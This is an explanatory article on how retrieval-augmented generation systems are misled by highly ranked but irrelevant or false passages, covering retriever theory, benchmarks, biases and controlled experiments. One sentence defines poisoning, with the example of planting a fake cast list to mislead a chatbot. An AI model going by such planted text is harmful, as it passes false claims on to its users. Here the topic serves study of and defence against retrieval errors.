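# Over-reliance on false-positive retrievals in retrieval-augmented generation

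## How generators use retrieved material, and what a false-positive retrieval is

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a retriever, which finds stored text related to the user's input, with a generator, which writes the output. The retriever ranks stored items by a score against the input and returns the top few. The generator, now usually a large language model, writes the answer from the input and the retrieved items. This lets the system use documents that its model never saw in training, or that have changed since. However, the system can also get a question wrong that the model would have answered correctly without retrieval.

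When asked who plays Jason on the American soap opera *General Hospital*, Llama-2-13B, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, correctly answers Steve Burton. It answers wrongly when the same question follows a retrieved sentence about Jason Gerhardt, an American actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) reports this case in a study of how fine-tuning can teach models to disregard such sentences. The sentence about Gerhardt is true and mentions an actor, a role and a Jason, but Jason is the actor's name, and the question is about a character named Jason.

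### Embeddings, similarity scores and top-k retrieval

Most retrievers in this literature compare embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a text, built so that texts with similar uses or meanings lie close together. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about "the bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage has the word "villain". A keyword system has trouble connecting the two, but their embeddings can lie close together. Karpukhin and colleagues trained one network to embed questions and another to embed passages, each producing 768 numbers. Training raised a question's similarity score with a passage that answers it and lowered its scores with other passages. Because the passage vectors do not depend on the question, they could compute them in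 advance for about 21 million hundred-word blocks of Wikipedia.

Their score is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Cosine similarity, which the retriever in *Dialog Inpainting* (2022) uses, divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so only their direction affects the score. The two scores are equal for vectors of length 1. As an invented example, suppose embeddings had two coordinates and the question about Jason had the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

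| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Gerhardt played Cooper Barrett | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Steve Burton plays Jason | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 | 0.80 |
| Mike Tyson's television appearances | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 | 0 |

All these vectors have length 1. If the Burton passage's embedding were (2, 0) instead, its inner product would double to 1.6 and the passage would rank first, but its cosine would stay at 0.80. So the choice of score can change a ranking, although Karpukhin and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried performed about equally well.

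Top-k retrieval returns the k passages with the highest scores. In the table, k = 1 gives the generator only the Gerhardt passage, and k = 2 adds the passage it needs. The basic procedure has no minimum score, so it returns k passages even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their retriever on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, and at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of the questions. For the remaining fifth or so, a generator given those 20 passages would not have received the answer.

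Parametric knowledge is what the generator can answer from its trained weights, without retrieval. The term goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. Their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Researchers usually measure parametric knowledge by asking the question without any documents, but this test is rough. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions without documents and then rearranged the options. The models stayed correct under all three arrangements on only 62% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Claims that a model "knew" an answer before retrieval misled it are therefore somewhat unreliable.

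### Three ways of joining retrieved material to a generator

The commonest method puts the retrieved text into the prompt. The model then predicts each next word from the passages, the question and whatever it has written so far. Lewis and colleagues did this one document at a time and averaged the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the input, y the output, z a retrieved document, and the sum runs over the top k documents. The weight p(z | x) is proportional to the exponential of the retriever's score. With the scores from the table and k = 2, the Gerhardt passage gets a weight of 0.54 and the Burton passage 0.46. If the generator would write "Steve Burton" with probability 0.2 after reading the Gerhardt passage and 0.9 after reading the Burton passage, the weighted average is about 0.52. A misleading passage therefore has more influence the higher it ranks. *Rethinking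 Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard a pipeline that puts all k passages into a single prompt. This pipeline has no explicit weights, so each passage's influence depends on the network's internal computation.

A second method retrieves a worked example, an earlier input together with its output, for the generator to adapt. A system translating "Close the valve before starting the pump" might retrieve a stored translation of "Open the valve before starting the pump". The generator can reuse nearly all of that translation, but copying the word for "open" would dangerously reverse the instruction. This kind of false positive is harder to discard than the Gerhardt sentence because most of it belongs in the output.

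*When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) measured the effect of such adaptation in a model that writes chest X-ray reports with existing reports as a guide. It used clinical F1, a score that rewards stating findings that are present and penalises stating ones that are not. Over 100 cases, the model scored 0.201 from the image alone, 0.402 with relevant reports and 0.043 with clinically mismatched ones. Generated and retrieved reports shared at least one finding in 91% of cases with relevant retrieval and in all cases with mismatched retrieval. Some shared findings are desirable when the retrieved report fits the case. But 95% of the reports written with relevant retrieval, and all of those written with mismatched retrieval, also contained a run of eight words that appeared in the retrieved text and not in the reference report. The model was copying in both conditions, and whether this helped depended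 on which reports the retriever had supplied.

The third method leaves the prompt alone and mixes two probability distributions over the next word:

p = (1 − λ) p_model + λ p_retrieved

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Through Memorization*, built a language model this way. For every position in a text collection, they stored a vector for the preceding text and the word that came next. To predict a word, the model finds the stored vectors nearest to the vector for the current text (1,024 in their experiments). Each neighbour adds exp(−distance) to the score of its stored next word, and the normalised scores make up p_retrieved. A word not stored with any of these neighbours gets zero probability.

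The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. Suppose that at the point where the actor's first name is due, the model alone gives "Steve", the right name, a probability of 0.6 and "Jason" 0.1, while the neighbours give "Jason" 0.9 and "Steve" 0. At λ = 0.25 the mixture gives "Steve" 0.45 and "Jason" 0.30, so the right name is still more likely. At λ = 0.65 it gives "Steve" 0.21 and "Jason" 0.62. "Jason" overtakes "Steve" at about λ = 0.36. The probabilities are made up, but both settings of λ come from Khandelwal and colleagues, who found 0.25 best when the stored text resembled the training text, and 0.65 best when they used stored books to adapt a model trained on Wikipedia. A fixed λ tuned for average performance applies to good and bad neighbours alike. It does limit the damage, because every word keeps at least the fraction 1 − λ of the probability the model gave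 it, whereas text in a prompt comes with no such guarantee.

### What counts as a false positive

The term "false positive" comes from the way search engineers count errors. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines precision as the number of true positives divided by the total number of true and false positives, which is the share of returned items that are relevant. A false-positive retrieval is an item that the retriever ranks highly although it does not support the correct output for the given input. A sentence that is a false positive for one question can be a gold passage for another, meaning a retrieved passage that supports the correct answer. The Gerhardt sentence, for example, is a gold passage if someone asks who played Cooper Barrett. People who build training and test sets also use "hard negative" for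 an item that closely resembles the query but does not answer it.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a relevant passage from a false positive. When a dataset came without marked passages, Karpukhin and colleagues treated the best keyword match containing the answer string as the relevant passage. But a passage can contain the words "Steve Burton" and have nothing to do with Jason. Lewis and colleagues also point out that a document without the exact answer may still contain clues that help a generator produce it. Both kinds of mislabelling affect counts of false positives.

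Several related terms describe what a passage contains or how it got there, and results from experiments with one kind of passage do not necessarily apply to another.

A random passage has no particular connection to the question. Yoran and colleagues used the top search result for a different question in the same dataset. For the Jason question, that could be a page about Mike Tyson's episode of *Law & Order: SVU*. A retriever would seldom rank such a passage highly. Random passages also do harm, but apparently in a different way from low-ranked results for the right question. When Yoran and colleagues examined errors on Natural Questions by hand, the wrong answer appeared in the retrieved text in 77% of cases with low-ranked results and 37% with random passages. The samples were small, at 40 cases per condition, but they suggest that much of the damage from random passages does not come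 from copying a wrong answer out of the text.

An out-of-scope passage is true but concerns a different entity, time or place from the one in the question. Wang and colleagues give the example of pairing the question of who was prime minister of India on February 10, 2012, with the fact that Atal Bihari Vajpayee held the office in 2002. Such a passage is a false positive when a retriever ranks it highly, and the Gerhardt sentence is a false positive of this kind.

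A counterfactual passage makes a false claim about exactly what the question asks, for instance that Vajpayee, rather than Manmohan Singh, was prime minister on that day in 2012. Wang and colleagues built matched pairs of out-of-scope and counterfactual passages to compare the two. The difference matters for any remedy, because a careful reader can reject the out-of-scope passage by comparing its date with the question's. The counterfactual passage has no such mismatch, so rejecting it takes outside knowledge or a second source.

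Poisoning means planting text in a collection so that a retriever will return it. For example, someone might add a fake cast list to a fan site to mislead a chatbot. Poisoning has its own security literature, whereas ordinary retrieval errors happen without an attacker.

### Help when relevant, no harm when not

Yoran and colleagues define robustness as meeting two conditions, that relevant retrieved text should improve a generator's performance and that irrelevant text should not hurt it. Either condition is easy to meet alone, the first by copying all retrieved text and the second by ignoring it.

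*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a requirement for each question. If the generator can answer correctly alone, it should do so whatever the retriever returns. If it can't, it should answer correctly when the retrieved text contains the answer and refuse otherwise. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factuality tests, names the four combinations of whether the generator can answer alone and whether the retrieved text contains the answer.

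| Generator alone | Retrieved text | Name in *IRB* | Robust behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Redundant | Correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Resilience | Correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Augmentation | Correct answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Hopeless | Refusal |

The Jason question belongs in the second row, but nothing in the input indicates which row a question belongs in. When a passage conflicts with the model's own answer, the passage may be wrong or the model's knowledge may be out of date, so always trusting one side will fail in either the second row or the third. *IRB* found that no model answered every question correctly even in the first row.

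Failure in the third row means ignoring good evidence, the opposite error. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists it as "parametric overreliance". *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found it in models with web search. These models often located relevant pages but answered from the short snippets in the search results without opening the pages, and those answers were more likely to be stale. Giving the models the relevant evidence directly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them, so poor search behavior only partly explains them.

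Most of these studies score answers by exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference apart from capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. The measure is easy to compute, but it is strict and can exaggerate harm. Yoran and colleagues examined Natural Questions cases where adding a low-ranked passage changed the automatic score from right to wrong. In 34% of them, the new answer was a paraphrase of the reference or a reasonable reply to an ambiguous question.

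A real drop in exact match does not establish that a model copied a wrong answer from the retrieved text either. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) counted how many correct answers models lost when retrieved text was added to the prompt. For models of up to 3 billion parameters, passages that contained the answer did about as much harm as noisy ones. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by editing a passage to support a specific wrong answer, then counting how often a model that was right without documents gives that answer.

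Exact match also gives no credit for abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a failure in which a model had documents about 2018 that did not mention fundraising and concluded that none had taken place. Declining would have been right in that case, but on the Jason question it would withhold an answer that the model had. Under exact match both refusals score 0, the same as naming the wrong actor, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the rates of correct, misled and abstaining answers together.

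## Why a close match need not be a relevant one: theory and tests of retrievers

An obvious improvement on a fixed λ is to lower it when the neighbours are far from the query. Biau and Boyer (2026) analysed such a rule mathematically in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*. They replaced text with a classification problem in which each input is a point in space, each answer is one of a finite set of labels, and the memory holds n labelled points. The model has no prompt and no network reading the passages, but it is simple enough to solve exactly.

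### Trust based on distance

For an input x, the retriever finds the k nearest stored points, and the share of them with label y is the retrieved probability of y. A frozen model supplies its own probability, and a gate λ(x) between 0 and 1 mixes the two. Biau and Boyer measure how well the neighbours fit the query with a trust weight:

w(x) = (1/k) Σ exp(−‖x − uⱼ‖²)

Here u₁ to uₖ are the neighbours. One that coincides with x contributes 1 to the sum, and a distant one contributes almost nothing. The gate should minimise

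L(λ) = E[cross-entropy of the mixture] + ζ · E[λ(x)(1 − w(x))]

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the mixture gives to the label that turns out to be true. The second term charges for using retrieval where the neighbours are distant, and ζ sets the price. If λ can only be 0 or 1, the best gate (their Proposition 1) turns retrieval on exactly when

ℓ_r(x) + ζ(1 − w(x)) < ℓ_LM(x)

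where ℓ_r and ℓ_LM are the cross-entropies of the retrieved labels and of the model alone.

The most important result for false positives is that, as the memory grows and k/n goes to zero, w(x) converges to exp(−d(x, S)²), where S is the region the memory covers and d(x, S) is the distance from x to that region. Inside S the distance is zero, so w tends to 1. The limit does not depend on the stored labels, so this happens even if every label near x is wrong.

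Biau and Boyer consider wrong labels in an appendix, where they let a fraction of the labels at each location come from a spurious distribution. They state correctly that this leaves w unchanged. Later in the same appendix, they say that w shrinks as corruption increases, which would shift the gate back to the model. This shrinkage does not follow from the limit, which depends only on distance. A bigger memory does not help either, because the retrieved probabilities converge to whatever mix of labels the memory holds at that location.

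Suppose the model alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and one wrong answer 0.4. Three neighbours lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Their contributions are 0.990, 0.961 and 0.961, so w is about 0.97, whether the neighbours carry the right answer or the wrong one. The distance penalty is negligible, since 1 − w is only 0.03. If all three carry the wrong answer, λ = 0.9 cuts the correct answer's probability to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

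The optimal gate does distinguish the two cases. If the correct answer is certain, ℓ_LM is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. With three wrong neighbours, ℓ_r is infinite and the gate keeps retrieval off. With three right ones, ℓ_r is zero and the gate turns retrieval on for any moderate ζ. But the gate distinguishes them only through ℓ_r, and calculating ℓ_r requires the true answer distribution. A running system doesn't have that distribution, so practical gates have to use estimates.

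The paper's measure of hallucination risk has the same weakness. It multiplies w by one minus the probability the system assigns to the neighbours' majority label. In the example, the model alone scores 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.58. The mixture at λ = 0.9 assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.94, so it scores 0.06. The measured risk falls by about nine tenths even though the wrong answer has become more likely.

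Biau and Boyer also tested the gate on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. They trained the base model on data with 30% of the labels replaced by random ones, but kept the correct labels in the memory. The gated mixture classified 95.4% of the test images correctly, against 94.4% for retrieval alone and 93.3% for the model alone. With 540 test images, the gain over retrieval alone is five images. When they added noise to the test images, the average w fell from 0.83 to 0.26 and the gate relied more on the model, as the theory predicts. Both tests used correct stored labels, so they involved distant neighbours but not close, wrong ones. They explain how they chose ζ but not how the gate obtained the true answer distribution for test images, so a gate that must estimate it may do worse.

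This theory explicitly assumes that nearby inputs have similar answers, which is why closeness is informative. Biau and Boyer express the assumption with a constant L, which limits how fast the answer probabilities can change with distance. The larger L is, the closer the neighbours have to be before their labels are very informative about x. Questions in ordinary language often break the assumption. Changing 2012 to 2002 in the question about India's prime minister changes the answer completely, though only one digit of the text is different. An embedding would have to place the two questions far apart despite their nearly identical text.

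### How many result sets a fixed dimension allows

Biau and Boyer take the embedding as given, so they don't address whether a better one could put the right documents first for every query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that the number of dimensions limits which combinations of documents a retriever can rank first. For example, suppose an embedding has two dimensions and four documents, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around a circle. A query is a direction, and the top two documents are the two nearest to it on the circle. These are always neighbours, so the retriever can never return A and C as the top two. If a question needs both, one of the top two results must be a false positive.

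With more dimensions, a retriever can return more combinations of documents. Weller and colleagues ask how many dimensions it takes before every set of k documents, out of n, is the top-k result for some query. They assume that all vectors have length 1 and require a margin γ, so each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. Without a margin, a rounding error or a small change of wording could reverse the ranking.

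The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. If two queries call for different sets, there is a document i that must beat a document j for one query and lose to it for the other, each time by 2γ. The two query vectors therefore have to lie at least 2γ apart, and balls of radius γ around all the query vectors do not overlap. Only (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls fit in d dimensions. There are C(n, k) possible sets, each with its own query, so

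d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues describe as roughly standard in practice, this gives at least 12 dimensions for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000.

This result depends on the margin. Sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant document can score above zero and every irrelevant one below zero, however small the margin. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite a classical result that the sign rank is 2k + 1 for the complete collection of k-document sets when there are at least 3k + 1 documents. Five dimensions are therefore enough for all pairs, however many documents there are. But the margin can be very small. For pairs from a million documents, the guaranteed margin they derive for the classical construction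 is about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

Bangachev and colleagues then showed that, with unlimited dimensions, the best margin for all k-document sets is about 1/(2√k). A dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to reach a margin of that order. For small k, going from a million documents to a trillion only about doubles the required dimension. At k = 100 the best possible margin is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions would achieve the 0.1 margin assumed for the figure of 425 above.

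Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit experimentally. They removed language from the test and optimised the query and document vectors directly against the correct results. For pairs, 45 dimensions could handle 626 documents. Extrapolating their curve gives about 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These limits partly reflect the training method. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, and Bangachev and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

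None of this shows that dimension causes the errors on everyday queries. The theorem requires a query for every possible set of documents. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and real questions call for very few of them. In the test set of Natural Questions, Weller and colleagues found no two documents that were relevant to the same question. The theorem also doesn't identify which sets will fail, and it doesn't cover a retriever that may make some mistakes, as they acknowledge. A RAG system usually tolerates mistakes, since it may need only one gold passage among its top 20. More direct evidence that size matters comes from Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych, who found in 2020, according to Weller and colleagues, that lower-dimensional embeddings produce more false positives, especially in large collections. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), citing earlier work, adds that dense embeddings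 degrade faster than keyword-style representations as a collection grows.

### What the LIMIT test measures

To test real retrievers on many combinations of documents, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents. Each document lists things that an invented person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query, and they always come from the same set of 46. Those 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, so the queries use nearly every pair. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 documents.

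The scores below are recall, the percentage of relevant documents that the system returned. BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. GTE-ModernColBERT stores a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) instead of one per document.

| System | Recall in top 2 of 46 documents | Recall in top 100 of 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 10.0 |
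| GritLM | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 97.8 | 93.6 |

The single-vector systems in the first four rows do badly on a task that a person would find trivial. The small version rules out a shortage of dimensions, the limit the theorem describes, as the main explanation. In the free-vector experiment, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and these systems have 3,072 or 4,096. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked things in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and it fell behind most of the single-vector models.

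Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to query encoders, the networks that produce a vector from the query's words alone. They kept the document vectors of two embedding models fixed. For each query in 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they gave an optimiser the relevant documents and used it to search for a query vector that would rank those documents first. These vectors gave a recall above 95% on nearly all the datasets, while the query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. Recall was measured with the system returning only as many documents as were relevant, which is strict, but a gap remained when it could return 100.

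The 95% ceiling is optimistic because it shows only that a good vector exists for each query, and a network may be unable to find that vector from the text. Training on more examples of the same kind helped little. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose relevant documents often share few words with the query, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model reached a recall of 0.982 on its training queries but 0.245 on new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly but scored 0.068 on the rest, even though all the relevant documents had appeared in training.

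Wikum and colleagues also proved that the right encoder can be hard to find even when a small network would work perfectly. In their construction, each document has a binary code, and each digit of the right code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. "Waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" differ in one term but call for very different documents. A learner that sees only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. Under some conditions, this applies to ordinary gradient-based training. The keyword rule is artificial, but it isolates the difficulty with questions that look alike and have different answers. Wikum and colleagues offer it as one possible reason for the gap.

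### Features that raise a passage's score without the answer

If the vector for a query does not capture what the user wants to know, other features of a passage can decide its rank. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of several such features in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators have marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. From each chosen fact they made a question that asks about the subject and has the object as its answer, such as "What series is Lost Verizon part of?" They then built two versions of a document that differed in one feature and compared the retriever's scores for them. Each test used 250 questions.

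Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) repeated four of these tests in *Masking or Mitigating?*, using six retrievers and 200 pairs per test. They report their results as paired t-statistics. A paired t-statistic is the average difference between the two scores divided by its standard error. Dividing t by the square root of 200 gives an effect size, the average difference in standard deviations. They give three of the averages below directly, and the one for literal match follows from their overall average of 8.72.

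| Bias | Favoured document | Other document | Mean absolute t | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The sentence with the answer, alone | The same sentence plus the rest of the article | 15.57 | 1.10 |
| Literal match | The subject's name as in the question | Another form of the name | 8.86 | 0.63 |
| Position | The answer at the start | The answer at the end | 5.28 | 0.37 |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences naming the subject | Two extra sentences not naming it | 5.17 | 0.37 |

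Individual retrievers vary widely. For literal match, Fayyaz and colleagues report t-values of 14.37 for one version of Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+, two widely used dense retrievers. With their 250 pairs, these are effects of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", for example, a document that uses the name "Seyhun" scores higher than the same document with "Houshang Seyhoun". The two studies differ somewhat on the order of the biases. Fayyaz and colleagues count position among the most serious and repetition as milder, but the averages for the two in the table are nearly equal.

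Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the brevity effect to how these retrievers compress a document. Many average the vectors of all its tokens, and others use the vector of one special token. In both cases, unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one.

Both documents in each of these pairs contain the answer, so preferring the shorter one does not produce a false positive. Another test compared a document whose first sentence contained the answer with one whose first sentence named the subject but did not give the answer. Most of the retrievers preferred the document with the answer, but the answer's presence often affected the score less than the superficial features did. Contriever without supervised training preferred the document without the answer.

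The four features cause more trouble when combined. Fayyaz and colleagues wrote short foil documents that name the subject twice and then add a sentence about it that does not answer the question. They paired each foil with a document that contains the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. When the question is who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeats the title and adds that the game received mixed reviews, while the other document names Ubisoft between passages about a town in Nigeria. Six dense retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of pairs. ColBERTv2, which keeps one vector per token, did so in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever trained for reasoning tasks, in 8.0%.

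These percentages are not estimates of how often a retriever fails in practice, because few collections contain answers buried in text about another subject. A sample of 60 retrieval failures that Fayyaz and colleagues examined gives a better idea of which features matter. Length again mattered most. They attributed 33 failures to long documents, 19 to a missing answer in the preferred document, 11 to literal matching, 6 to repetition and 2 to position, with some failures in more than one group.

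The foils did not mislead the generator much. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly with the answer-bearing document. With the foil, it did slightly worse than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. Its accuracy fell well below the no-document level only when the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the foil. A retriever's bias towards short, repetitive text can therefore displace the answer-bearing document, and it can also bring in a passage with a false answer for the generator to copy.

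### Whether rewriting the query helps

Many RAG systems rewrite the user's question before searching, so Goyal and colleagues tested whether this reduces the four biases. In the simplest method, a language model rephrases the question. In HyDE, the model writes a hypothetical passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage instead. Query2Doc adds such a passage to the original question. Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, generated the rewrites, and a smaller Qwen3 model gave similar results.

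Rephrasing seemed to work best, lowering the mean absolute t-statistic by 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02, compared with reductions of 20% for HyDE and 30% for Query2Doc. But a t-statistic falls whenever the scores become noisier, even if the retriever is just as sensitive to the feature. Goyal and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the scores and each feature. After rephrasing, the correlation with repetition more than doubled, and the correlation with answer position rose by 373% from a low starting point. They concluded that much of the apparent improvement came from noise.

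The foil test supports this reading. Three retrievers had picked the document with the answer in 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of cases. With rephrased questions, the figures were 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6%. HyDE raised them to 2.8%, 4.0% and 20.0%, but the foil still ranked ahead in at least four cases out of five. The best result, 26.0%, came from a version of HyDE that first trained the language model on the original article behind each test pair, which a system searching for an unknown document could not do.

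HyDE can also create a false positive by itself. When asked where Cesare Mori was born, the model wrote a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia. Searching with that passage favors text about the wrong man, so a retriever that matches it more closely returns worse results. Query2Doc keeps the original question next to the invented text, which may be why it reduced position bias by 47% while HyDE slightly increased it. For one of the six retrievers, COCO-DR, however, both methods nearly doubled the average bias.

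Brevity bias persisted under every method. Even with rephrasing, its t-statistic was 6.62, and noise may account for some of the drop to that value. Goyal and colleagues suspect that document vectors encode some of these preferences, in which case changing the query cannot remove them.

### Changing the retriever, and reading the passages again

The usual way to make a retriever more discriminating is to train it on hard negatives, so that plausible but wrong items move away from the query. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RePair* that this uses only half of the information in a mistake. A top-ranked false positive ranks highly because it is right in most respects, but it is wrong in some detail. They therefore edit the wrong detail and train on both versions.

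Their system retrieves images for captions and captions for images with CLIP, a model that embeds both in the same space. It collects the highest-ranked wrong results for each training query, and a language model discards any that do fit the query or whose labelled correct answer does not. An image editor then corrects the mismatched image. For example, when CLIP returned a picture of several players for a caption about someone playing chess alone, the editor changed the picture to show a single player. The system produces three edited candidates and keeps the one closest to the original, so that little else changes. Training moves the corrected image closer to the caption in the embedding space and the original further away. It compares the two images within the same small group of examples so that the contrast is not lost among thousands of easy ones.

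Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the share of correct top results on COCO30K, a set of about 29,000 captioned photographs, from 60.5% to 62.6% when searching for captions and from 44.2% to 46.1% when searching for images. Using the same false positives as hard negatives without editing them gave 60.8% and 44.2%, hardly any improvement. Editing examples that CLIP had not got wrong gave no improvement either, so the method depends on both CLIP's mistakes and the edits that correct them. Liu and colleagues also checked 800 edited examples by hand and judged more than 92% to be valid contrasts.

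The gain is about two percentage points, and most image searches on COCO30K still rank a wrong picture first. Liu and colleagues did not test text passages, which are easier to edit, but a changed name or date may be harder to detect in an embedding than a changed picture. The method would still suit the errors in this section well, because correcting "Jason Gerhardt, known for playing Cooper Barrett" to answer the question about the character Jason would give a retriever two sentences that differ in little besides the relevant fact.

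A more radical change is to keep several vectors per document. ColBERT matches each query token to the most similar token in the document and adds up the similarity scores. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) reports that earlier work had left open whether a single vector about as large as all the small ones together could work as well. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed queries and documents for which a single vector must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document first, while a set of vectors of moderate total size is enough. Multi-vector models also did better on Garg and Shiragur's benchmark, which was based on this construction, and fine-tuning improved them much more than it improved single-vector models. However, using several vectors takes more storage and computation, and it did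 not protect ColBERTv2 against the foils.

A reranker processes the query together with each passage on the retriever's shortlist. It can therefore compare their words directly and detect that Jason Gerhardt is not the character in the question. A retriever that computed its passage vectors in advance cannot make this comparison. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries of the small LIMIT test in one prompt, and it matched every query to the right documents. The best single-vector system had found 54.3% of the right documents in its top two results.

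The reranker reads only what the first search returns, however, because reading 21 million passages for every question would be far too slow. On the full LIMIT test, the best single-vector retriever had 18.9% of the relevant documents in its top 100, so even a perfect reranker of that list would miss the other 81%. Keyword search could supply a better list on LIMIT, but a worse one where the documents use different words from the query. *With Argus Eyes* offers another way to find gaps in the list, by training a small classifier to predict which entities a given retriever tends to miss.

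Reranking also selects for passages that look relevant to a careful reader, and controlled experiments indicate that the false positives that survive it are more misleading. It helps least against a counterfactual passage, such as the one naming Vajpayee as prime minister in 2012, because a reranker that scores only relevance is likely to rank such a passage first.

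## Controlled experiments in which one retrieved passage is wrong

Ranking the passage about Vajpayee first does no damage unless the generator repeats it. To measure how often that happens, the experiments in this section hold the question fixed and change only the passage. Simply comparing answers after good and bad retrievals would overstate the effect of bad passages, because retrieval often fails on obscure subjects, which the generator is also likely to get wrong without a passage. Many of the experiments also count only questions that the model answers correctly without a passage, so that a wrong answer afterwards probably comes from the passage.

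Such experiments still need a control with good passages. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and it answered 74 correctly without retrieved passages. When given three false passages, GPT-4o got 56.8% of those 74 wrong. But it also got 37.8% wrong when given three Wikipedia passages that Yigit-Sert found by searching for the question together with its correct answer. The false content therefore accounts for only about 19 percentage points of the drop in accuracy.

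*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) replaces an earlier set of results in which a rounding rule had altered at least one passage even in the supposedly clean condition. In the new runs, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B received three passages per question. Of the questions it had answered correctly from the original passages, the model failed 0.4% when no passage was altered, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these failures were refusals. Even with two altered passages, the model repeated a planted value in only 23.5% of cases.

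### Scoring how much a passage distracts

Some wrong passages mislead much more than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage. They told it to answer from the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is the probability that the model does not refuse:

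DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 after the passage about Mike Tyson and 0.3 after the one about Jason Gerhardt. The passages' distracting effects are then 0.1 and 0.7. Calculating the score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

A passage can score high even when the model answers correctly, because the model may ignore the instruction and answer from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score to rank passages for the same question, reasoning that this tendency would raise all their scores similarly. This assumption may fail for an irrelevant passage containing a clue that helps the model recall the right answer.

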